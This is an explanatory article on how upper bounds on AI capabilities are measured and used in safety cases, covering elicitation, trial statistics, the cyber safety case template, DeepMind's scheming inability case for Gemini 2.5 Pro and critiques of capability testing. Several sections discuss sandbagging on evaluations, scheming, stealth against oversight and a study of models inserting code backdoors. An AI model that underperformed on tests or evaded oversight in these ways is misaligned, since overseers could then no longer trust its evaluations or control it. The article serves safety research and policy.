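# Upper bounds on AI capabilities: how they are measured and how they guide safety decisions

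## What it means to bound what a model can do

An upper bound on an AI model's capability is a supported claim that the model cannot do a given thing, or cannot do it more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. A lower bound is a demonstration that the model has at least a given level of capability. AI developers and governments rely on upper bounds when they decide what to train, release and restrict. Upper bounds are much harder to support than lower bounds because one success proves an ability, while an upper bound has to cover every setup of the model within some class, including those nobody has tried.

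A harmless example shows why it is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where certain credentials were. This shows that such an agent can publish an app, but not how often it would succeed. A failure would have shown much less, since a better prompt or a way past one stuck web form might have changed the result. Kapoor and colleagues use "upper bound" for the best performance a tester can get from an agent, which is a lower bound in the terms defined above.

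Much of the demand for upper bounds comes from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Another is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. To release a model without the safeguards a threshold requires, a developer has to establish an upper bound on the model's abilities that falls below that threshold.

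### Where a model's abilities come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build these models. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a network of simple processing units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Reinforcement learning trains it further with rewards and penalties, based on people's ratings of its outputs or, in mathematics and programming, on a program that checks whether its answers are right.

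Performance also depends on what happens after training. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This takes more computing power for each question but lets a model solve harder problems. Performance also depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

It is therefore unclear what a capability bound applies to. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) distinguishes two natural choices, the bare model (the weights alone) and the whole deployed system, including its prompt template, scaffold and tools. If the bound applies to the bare model, a prompt or a tool's output is just another input, while fine-tuning produces a different model. If it applies to the deployed system, changing the prompt template, scaffold or tools produces a different system. The claim "this model cannot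 book a flight" may be true of the weights with a plain prompt and false a week later, when someone connects a browser. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that even when outsiders cannot fine-tune a model, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve.

### The parts of a precise bound

Suppose the organisers of a weekly cryptic-crossword contest worry that entrants will cheat with a small model that runs on a phone. They need a bound more specific than "the model can't do cryptic crosswords", which is too vague to check. A usable bound could be that, with 95% confidence, version 2.1 of the model finishes fewer than 6% of the contest's puzzles within the hour when it runs on a phone with a dictionary and no internet connection. The bound would apply even if someone spent up to two months of an engineer's time on prompting and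 fine-tuning the model, and it would expire after a year.

Each part of that sentence rules out a way for the claim to fail unnoticed. The version matters because the next release may be better. The task has to be the contest's own puzzles, since other crosswords may be easier or harder. The dictionary and the hour specify the model's tools and budget, and the two months specify the elicitation effort, or how hard someone works to draw out the model's full ability. The success rate distinguishes a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does. The organisers can use the confidence level to judge how far luck could explain the result. The claim needs an expiry date because people keep finding better ways to use an old model.

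Published research mostly leaves these parts out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models. Of the papers whose full text was available, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6% disclosed tool use. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

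The omitted settings can greatly affect a score. For one programming benchmark, Gringras and Salahshoor worked out how a top score of 80.8% could fall to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades in model, tools and settings. They estimated six of the steps from the nearest published comparisons, and the three measured steps each involved a change to an older model, so the 9.9% illustrates how losses compound and is not a measured score. NIST, the US standards agency, also complains that many evaluations across the field do not state precisely what they measured.

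### From a test to a bound

Josh Clymer's 2025 essay for Redwood Research, *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, gives the most explicit account of how a test could yield an upper bound. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, meaning a number that the models under test will not exceed on a chosen measure of risk in a given deployment. Such an evaluation typically has four steps, which the crossword contest can illustrate.

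1. The organisers choose a risk metric, a number that tracks the harm they care about. Here it is how many of the year's 50 puzzles an entrant could finish by handing them to the phone model.
2. They construct a proxy task, something similar to the real one or made of its easier parts. They commission 50 new puzzles from the contest's usual setters, so that the model cannot have met the answers in training.
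3. They elicit. A team writes and rewrites prompts, adds a dictionary and a program that checks letters against the grid, and fine-tunes the model on ten years of old puzzles with their solutions.
4. They extrapolate from the proxy to the metric. If the evidence supports a rate of at most 5.8% on the new puzzles, and contest puzzles are no easier, an entrant could expect about three finished puzzles a year at most.

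Clymer's example is a study of whether models could insert backdoors (hidden ways into a program) into a company's code. The metric was proportional to the number of backdoors inserted over a deployment, and the proxy was a set of software problems. A team of testers prompted models to carry out promising attacks, and the researchers then made a conservative statistical estimate for real use.

Any of the four steps can go wrong even if the other three go well. In the crossword example, the first step is probably the weakest, because an entrant stuck on three clues could cheat with a model that can't finish a whole puzzle, and the metric would miss this. The choice of proxy rests on a similar assumption. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 account of industry practice, describes tests built around bottlenecks. If experts think that a lack of laboratory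 skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, testers check whether the model supplies that skill. The resulting bound depends on the experts being right about the bottleneck.

Many researchers would object to the word "upper" in Clymer's definition. Mahran calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) likewise treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound, and asks developers to publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions. A test score on its own shows only that the model can do at least that well. Treating it as an upper bound requires assuming that the testers got at least as much out of the model as anyone or anything will in deployment. The two sides disagree mainly about when that assumption is believable.

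Clymer splits the premise in two, because a model can do better in the world than in the test for two reasons. The first is that someone outside the test is better at using it. Human-bounding elicitation addresses this by having a team of testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, and it is checked by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber and outclass the lone terrorists they represent, but they do not outclass everyone who works on openly available models, whose methods keep improving. Clymer proposes repeating the test as those methods appear, which works as long as the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers and can still react. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't withdraw them if a repeated test gives a bad result.

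The second reason concerns the model itself, since real use may trigger behaviour that the test did not. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts one definition from the philosophical literature, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model might therefore fail a test because it lacks the ability or only because it did not use it. The worrying version is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Generalization-bounding elicitation tries to cover this by testing a stand-in that behaves as badly as the real model plausibly could in deployment, such as a copy given further training meant to remove the underperformance. In the crossword case, the organisers would ask whether the phone model might do poorly on anything that looks like a trial but well in the contest.

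According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice similarly requires signatories to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests, and to match their elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use.

### What a run of failures shows

Say the elicitation was as good as it could be, and the phone model still finished none of the 50 test puzzles. The best single estimate of its success rate is zero, but a low rate could easily produce the same run of failures. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

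*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Any success rate above about 5.8% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. That is all that 50 clean failures establish. (Some statisticians put 2.5% in each tail instead, which gives 7.1%, so a report should state the convention.)

After more than about 30 trials without a success, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this shortcut at a time when many were claiming zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations.

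At a 1% success rate, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. The table gives the same calculation for tests of different sizes, pessimistically assuming that the true rate equals the upper bound.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
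|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.99% |
| 300 | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To be reasonably confident that the adversary won't succeed even once, then, testers need far more trials than the adversary has attempts, about sixty times as many in the last row. Running that many trials is infeasible for a widely used product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly concludes that rare harmful answers are bound to occur at that scale, and that finding them by repeated sampling takes too much computing power.

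Jones and colleagues tried to get around the shortage of trials by measuring how likely each query was to produce the unwanted answer, which is informative even when every observed answer is harmless. Most queries have a tiny probability of producing it, but a few have a much larger one and account for much of the risk. The researchers used the ten highest probabilities in a small test set to fit a line showing how the extremes grow with the number of queries, then extended the line. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used samples of 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method gives a decent early warning, but it doesn't provide an upper bound, because forecasts of this kind underestimated the risk 34% of the time across all their settings.

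### What the trials have to resemble

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the attempts that matter. Fifty runs of one prompt on one puzzle support a bound for little beyond that prompt and that puzzle. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer worried about misuse nearly always needs the second figure, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that population.

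Even the wider population may be the wrong one. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their misuse experiments cover only adversaries who do not adapt. A real adversary reads the failed answer, changes the prompt and tries again, so the thousandth attempt may have a far better chance than the first. More trials of the original kind would only narrow the bound around a naive user's success rate, but the organisers of the crossword contest, or a developer facing a weapons threshold, need to know the rate for the most skilled person they are trying to stop. The trials therefore have to use the strongest setup that the claim is meant to cover, even when that setup is so expensive that only a few dozen runs are possible.

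## The view that testing can show a model is unable to cause harm

A developer that can do only a few dozen runs can learn more from them by testing easier tasks. Suppose the phone model from the crossword contest fails all 50 puzzles in a beginners' book, even after an engineer has worked on it for two months. Its success rate on beginners' puzzles could still be as high as 5.8%, but its rate on the much harder contest puzzles is presumably far lower. People who think testing can show that a model is unable to cause harm reason in the same way. A serious crime, such as breaking into a power company's network, takes several skills. Testers choose skills that the crime requires, give the model exercises that need only those skills, and work hard to make it succeed. If it still falls well short, they conclude that it can't carry out the crime.

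Testing each step of an attack separately can give a much lower upper bound on a model's success rate than testing the whole attack. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and a model has failed 50 trials at each. Even if its true success rate on every step were 5.8%, it would complete the whole attack only about once in 88,000 attempts (0.058^4), provided that the steps succeed or fail independently. Failing all 200 trials of the whole attack would have bounded the rate at only about 1.5%. The advantage shrinks if the attacker can retry a failed step or do it without the model, so anyone making this argument has to specify who the attacker is and what they can do unaided.

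Supporters also point out that many safety decisions already depend on this reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, calls it the implicit argument behind every use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. Another attraction is that nobody has to find out what the model's goals are, because a model that can't do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever it is trying to do.

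### One of four arguments for safety

Engineers in other industries set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until it is decommissioned.

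Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments a developer could make about an advanced AI system into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power.
- Control: the system might manage it if unrestricted, but existing measures such as monitoring prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
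- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in this order as models become more capable, so inability is the first argument to be useful and the first to stop working.

In Clymer and colleagues' account, an inability argument starts with a red team, testers who play the attacker. The red team lists strategies for causing the unacceptable outcome and designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the proxy tasks, for example on human demonstrations, and shows that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after this training as strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies that the demonstrations contain.

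The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out this last requirement as difficult, because no red team will find the best possible scaffolding for every task. A developer could repeat the tests as scaffolding improves, and could also argue that the improvements will be small.

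### The cyber template, level by level

The most detailed plan for such an argument is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the AI Security Institute. It starts from the claim that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to rest on a test result or a document. Each step needs an assumption that the smaller claims are together enough to establish the larger one. The template also records "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

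The argument first divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Together these cover every cyberattack by definition, so this step is sound. But nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. This half of the argument therefore doesn't depend on the model being unable to cause harm. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

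For conventional attacks, the next level down consists of risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the system helps a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that this help does not bring the analyst up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, assuming that a system that cannot help with those cannot help with harder ones. This step of the argument fails if they have overlooked an easier route. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues advise developers to work with national cybersecurity authorities on the list of risk models.

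The level below the risk models consists of proxy tasks, which here are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the player has to retrieve a string of characters hidden in a computer system. Each set has a threshold score that corresponds to the skill of attackers one level more capable. Linking the tasks to the risk models requires assuming that the exercises predict real skill and that the thresholds separate systems that would be useful to the attacker from those that would not. Developers can check both assumptions by having people of known experience do the exercises, though volunteers in a study don't have a criminal's motives or constraints. Evaluators under commercial pressure might also choose exercises that their model does badly on.

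The developer then chooses the evaluation settings. People can attempt the exercises with the system's help, or the system can attempt them as an agent, alone or with some human guidance. The agent settings matter because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that can do more than the attacker could by chatting with the model. At this level, the developer assumes that the chosen settings cover the ways the attacker would use the system.

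The scores at the bottom of the argument support the claims above them only if the testers made no serious errors and drew out enough of the system's ability. Goemans and colleagues' most demanding standard for the testers' effort is to keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains tail off. They rely mainly on fine-tuning to counter sandbagging, because they think a scheming model could not resist it without a sudden and significant jump in ability. They admit that fine-tuning can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as poor demonstrations. People who believe tests can never supply an upper bound reject the argument at this level, however careful the levels above it are.

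### A branch with invented scores

Suppose a developer fills in the data analyst branch and gets these median numbers of solved exercises. All figures are invented.

| Who attempts the exercises | Finding vulnerabilities (of 40) | Exploiting them (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 6 | 2 |
| Apprentices with internet search | 19 | 12 |
| Non-experts with the model's help | 10 | 4 |
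| The model as an agent | 9 | 3 |

The developer has set its limits at 14 and 8, well below the apprentices' scores. The model and the people it helps stay under both, so the developer concludes that the model can't raise a non-expert to apprentice level.

Then a reviewer reads the transcripts and notices that the software around the agent cut off the output of every command after 50 lines, so the model never saw much of what it was searching for. After the fault is fixed, the agent solves 22 and 13 exercises, more than the apprentices did. A non-expert could run the same agent, so the conclusion no longer holds, even though the risk model, exercises, baselines and choice of settings were all sound.

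The margin would have been large enough if the fault had lowered the agent's score by only four exercises in each set, since the corrected scores of 13 and 7 would still have been under the limits. A margin protects the claim only against errors smaller than itself, and the developer has to guess in advance how large the errors might be.

The argument can fail because of a mistake unrelated to the model. For example, the people recruited as apprentices might each have had five years' experience. If true apprentices solve only 8 and 4 exercises, non-experts with the model's help have already caught up with them.

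This branch depends on at least seven assumptions: that the developer picked the easiest risk models, that the exercises predict real skill, that the thresholds are right, that the settings cover real use, that the runs were free of errors, that the testers tried hard enough and that the model wasn't sandbagging. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true would be 0.95^7, or about 70%. The other 30% is the chance that at least one is false, in which case the argument fails but the model may still be harmless. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later research use probabilities.

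### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that the model, when used inside the company, was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend).

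Phuong and colleagues argue that a scheming model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and the model would need it at the level of the most skilled humans. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting the model runs in, and it would need at least a basic level of this. They based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Because the model would need both abilities, a clear failure on either would be enough for the argument, and they argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one.

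*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model family, gives the scores. Testers gave a preview version of the model 50 attempts at each of five stealth challenges and eleven situational awareness challenges, with scaffolding that had it reason in writing and reflect on its plans. It solved two of the stealth challenges, with success rates of about 44% and 35%, which Google described as similar to human performance. It solved two of the situational awareness challenges, with a best rate of 42%, and never succeeded at eight others. After 50 failures, the true success rate on each of those eight could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

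Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical capability level for this risk, the point at which Google could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The model had matched people on two of the stealth challenges, so the conclusion depended largely on its limited situational awareness, which Google cited as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low.

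Google sets "alert thresholds" significantly below its critical levels to leave a margin for error. A model that stays under an alert threshold should be unlikely to reach the critical level before the next round of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for cybersecurity after solving six of twelve hard challenges. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but began to test more often and brought forward its safeguards.

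### The outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people with backgrounds in safety engineering and AI, who spent about four person-months on the case. The reviewers praised its clear structure and the decision to publish the tests, but found important gaps. They could not tell whether the case had informed the model's release or was only research, and they could not find a definition of severe harm. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

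They rated the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. For both abilities, the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does badly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim the safety case depends on, that the model lacks the ability in real use.

The reviewers then built three counter-cases, each arguing that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first concerns the tests. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging. Nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges required noticing the same kind of obstacle, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model can fail all nine for a single reason, such as clumsiness with tools, which would be weak evidence about its awareness. Only two of the five stealth challenges meaningfully supported the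 claim of inability. The reviewers added that safety engineers typically want to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Their second counter-case is against the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster than people and at a larger scale, many copies can share the same flaw, and they can produce more output than anyone has time to check. Companies also have economic reasons to supervise them less closely. The third is that product tests alone are never enough in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators also expect evidence about how the organisation works.

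Barrett and colleagues also looked for severe harm that had required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they reveal little about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need. They weaken the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, although the Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

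DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. Phuong and colleagues had raised many of the same objections in their own paper, including sandbagging, the small number of human participants and the possibility that the challenges were too hard or too specific. They judged that the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither estimated these remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

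How much this matters depends partly on the purpose of the case. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard of a high-stakes release decision, but a research paper can reasonably leave out full engineering documentation. The weak link between the tests and real use is a problem for either purpose, because it affects whether the conclusion follows from the test results.

Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called this testing approach exploratory and did not tie it to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, and Google again concluded that the model was below the critical level. In April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google published a version of its framework that included a formal capability level for stealth and situational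 awareness.

### When the argument lapses

Supporters accept that an inability argument covers one model in one setting. A safety case for a model that runs on the developer's own servers does not carry over to a release of its weights. The developer can't reverse such a release, so Goemans and colleagues say it needs more foresight. Clymer and colleagues want each safety case to cover a fixed period, with auditors who keep checking it and regulators who revoke approval as soon as new evidence invalidates it. Such evidence could include a new way of prompting the model.

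Changes to the model can also invalidate the argument. Google repeats its full assessment when a later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, if the change could undermine the reasons for calling the risk acceptable. DeepMind meant its scheming case to cover immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues objected that the case had no measurable criterion for when it would expire, even though DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities the case relied on the model lacking. Situational awareness makes an agent more useful, as do the planning and creativity that contribute to stealth.

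Supporters also do not claim that the argument is always strong enough while it can still be made. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched an inability case for a current system in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, but declined to say that it would be sufficient even in the near term. The AI Security Institute considers its template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the thresholds. Small errors in the tests or the thresholds then matter more, and sandbagging becomes harder to dismiss. For more capable systems, the institute expects developers to argue from safeguards instead, though such arguments will usually still need some claim about what the model cannot do.

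## The view that no test can show what a model cannot do

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper bound on its abilities. The two are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that tests also can't reliably predict what later models will be able to do, or settle how much danger comes from AI systems that act on their own. They think these limits apply to any method that measures ability by observing behaviour, and that more thorough testing therefore won't remove them.

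They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether a model could perform better than it did in their tests. Someone may later improve its performance by fine-tuning it or building better scaffolding. For example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one set of software vulnerabilities from 5% to 71%. A model can also learn from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails the exercises for every step of an attack might look safe under the cyber template but learn the missing skills from a manual that the attacker pastes in.

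### Assumptions behind a reassuring result

In an earlier paper, Barnett and Thiergart listed what developers and regulators have to assume when they rely on evaluations, and argued that nobody could yet justify many of these assumptions. They wanted any regulation based on evaluations to halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the assumptions lack a good justification.

One assumption is that the testers have thought of every serious threat. This is false if they have missed even one, and AI systems may find threats that people would not. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomes, which might spot a biological threat that human experts have missed.

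Testers also assume that their proxy tasks are a good guide to the real ones. This is false if the proxy tasks are too narrow or exclude an approach that the real setting allows. For example, a model in a capture-the-flag exercise on a sealed network cannot email an employee to ask for a password.

Forecasts about later models, including those behind Google's alert thresholds, depend on precursors, which are easier abilities that developers expect to see before the dangerous ones. If a developer tests every six months, the precursor must appear at least six months before the dangerous ability, plus the time needed to build safeguards. With a shorter gap, the warning comes too late. There is no warning at all if both abilities have a common cause and appear together, and a better elicitation method could also raise both at once. The developer can still test the finished model for misuse and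 decide not to release it. But if the model has harmful goals, the danger may begin before that test, during training or internal use.

The remaining assumption is that testers elicited enough of the model's capabilities, and how much is enough depends on the threat. To rule out human misuse, testers only need to elicit more than attackers would. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 fell short. To rule out harm from an autonomous system, testers have to elicit as much as the model itself would, and the model may be far better at using its abilities than they are.

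### When the model does not cooperate

A model with harmful goals might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out a circularity in DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind tested whether the model was aware of its situation, but a model with even modest awareness would have the means and a reason to fail that test.

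Barnett and Thiergart think fine-tuning might prevent sandbagging where people can supply training examples, such as known software vulnerabilities, but not for kinds of vulnerability that no human has found. In an essay for Redwood Research, Clymer suggests that this problem may become serious only when models are far better than people. A person can spend a week judging or constructing something that an AI agent produces in five minutes, so testers could keep up with a somewhat better model. Reinforcement learning can also reward success without a human demonstration, but it works only if the model tries the winning strategy, which a sandbagging model could avoid.

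Mahran proves a formal version of the worry. If a strong model can tell apart every pair of inputs that a weaker model can, there is a way for it to answer exactly as the weaker model does, and no test that reads only its answers can reveal the difference. A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one in this way, because if two questions look identical to a model but have no correct answer in common, it must get at least one of them wrong.

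The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that the model could work it out, and it covers only systems that keep no memory between questions. It still allows an upper bound if the model passes every test it can, because a failure then shows that the model lacks the ability. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model cannot do something has to assume that the model is cooperating.

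### Failed predictions and unexplored models

Even without sandbagging, researchers have a poor record of saying what language models can't do. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) argues that no law limits language models in the way that physical laws stop a tower or hot-air balloon from reaching the Moon. Some critics said that because models do a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text they produce, they could never reason beyond a fixed number of steps, but chain of thought got around this limit. Others said that a model could not surpass its training data, but models trained on weak players' chess games learned to play at a higher level than any game they had seen. Carlini admits he was just as wrong from about 2018 to 2021, when he dismissed language models as toys.

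Carlini also thinks a plateau is possible, and he concludes only that people should have wide margins of error. Most of the failed predictions were about all future language models, so they are stronger evidence against forecasts than against a measured bound on one model. For example, version 3 of the crossword model can't refute a claim about version 2.1. But he adds that in several cases, the model that disproved a prediction already existed when the researcher made it, which is a reason for caution about bounds on current models too.

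Aaron Scher, who works on AI governance, argues that nobody studies a model for long enough to find the limit of what it can do. His example is the claim that today's best models could automate 95% of AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years, with a tenth of the computing power used in pretraining. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to think this is false, but he sees no way to refute it. A serious attempt to test it would take years of work on one model, and developers replace their base models in a little under a year. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years. Scher thinks the last model researchers fully explored was BERT, a family of language models from 2018, because thousands of people spent years working on it.

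The problem was already apparent when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Anthropic's Jack Clark commented that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of the model's abilities (quoted in Willison, 2023). *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, an online essay that draws on research at the AI company Conjecture, argues that competition leads companies to start on new models before they have explored their existing ones. A model that has only just reached a red line in tests may therefore have undiscovered abilities well beyond it.

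One reply to the essay estimates that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out abilities on tasks that are easy to check, so a cautious tester could measure a model on those tasks and assume it could do equally well on messier ones. Spending far more computing power on each answer might give people the abilities of models expected 6 to 12 months later, but at much higher cost. Another reply objects that such a rough bound is not enough for high assurance, because current elicitation methods would probably fail on sufficiently advanced systems.

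Scher's argument shows that developers haven't found their models' ceilings because they haven't put in enough effort, which time and money could remedy. Barnett and Thiergart make the stronger claim that developers can't find them. Scher's argument matters most when people will keep using a model for years, for instance after a thief takes its weights or a government halts the training of new models.

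### Guarantees and probabilistic bounds

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes strict guarantees from probabilistic bounds. A strict guarantee, which he thinks is unachievable, would be almost a mathematical proof that a model won't behave in a certain way, whatever elicitation methods people invent later. A probabilistic bound is a forecast of the range of abilities that people might get from the model, together with an agreed threshold. If the 95% upper estimate crosses the threshold, the developer treats the model differently, even if nobody has seen it perform at that level.

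Such a forecast would start from the testers' effort and results. After putting $1 million and ten person-years into one model, for example, they would predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much effort could achieve, allow for better methods, and check their earlier forecasts against what had happened since. This only works if extra effort has fairly regular returns. The forecast could be narrow enough to use if a new scaffold rarely doubles the performance of a well-tested model, but it will be too wide to rule out much if new methods often make models ten times better.

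A probabilistic upper bound depends on assumptions, but so does a lower bound when it is applied outside the test. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with two imaginary models that take a test for bioweapons knowledge. One is a look-up table of the answers to those questions, so it passes but can do nothing else. The other recognises the test questions and sends them to an incompetent component, so it fails despite being dangerous everywhere else. Neither model is realistic, but the scores alone could not show how either behaves outside the test. The need for an assumption is therefore not enough reason to reject upper bounds, and the dispute is about how believable the assumption is.

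### How far the impossibility claim reaches

The bound on the crossword model was probabilistic and covered at most two months of an engineer's work. Someone might get better performance from the model with two years of work, but that wouldn't refute the bound.

A different engineer might also do better within the two months. The organisers could estimate this risk by hiring 19 engineers to work separately, each on their own copy of the model. If a twentieth comes from the same pool, each of the 20 is equally likely to get the best result, so the newcomer has a 5% chance of beating all the others (ignoring ties). The best of the 19 results is therefore a 95% upper bound on what the newcomer will achieve, even if nobody has come close to the model's ceiling. This bound applies to only one newcomer. If 1,000 newcomers each make the same effort, the chance that at least one of them beats the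 19 is 1,000/1,019, or about 98%.

The impossibility claim therefore does not rule out a probabilistic bound on a fixed model with a limited budget. Barnett and Thiergart nearly accept this when they say that tests could in principle assess misuse. But the bound depends on new users resembling the people in the test. If the weights leak, attackers can keep working for years and use methods that don't exist yet, and their budget no longer has a known limit.

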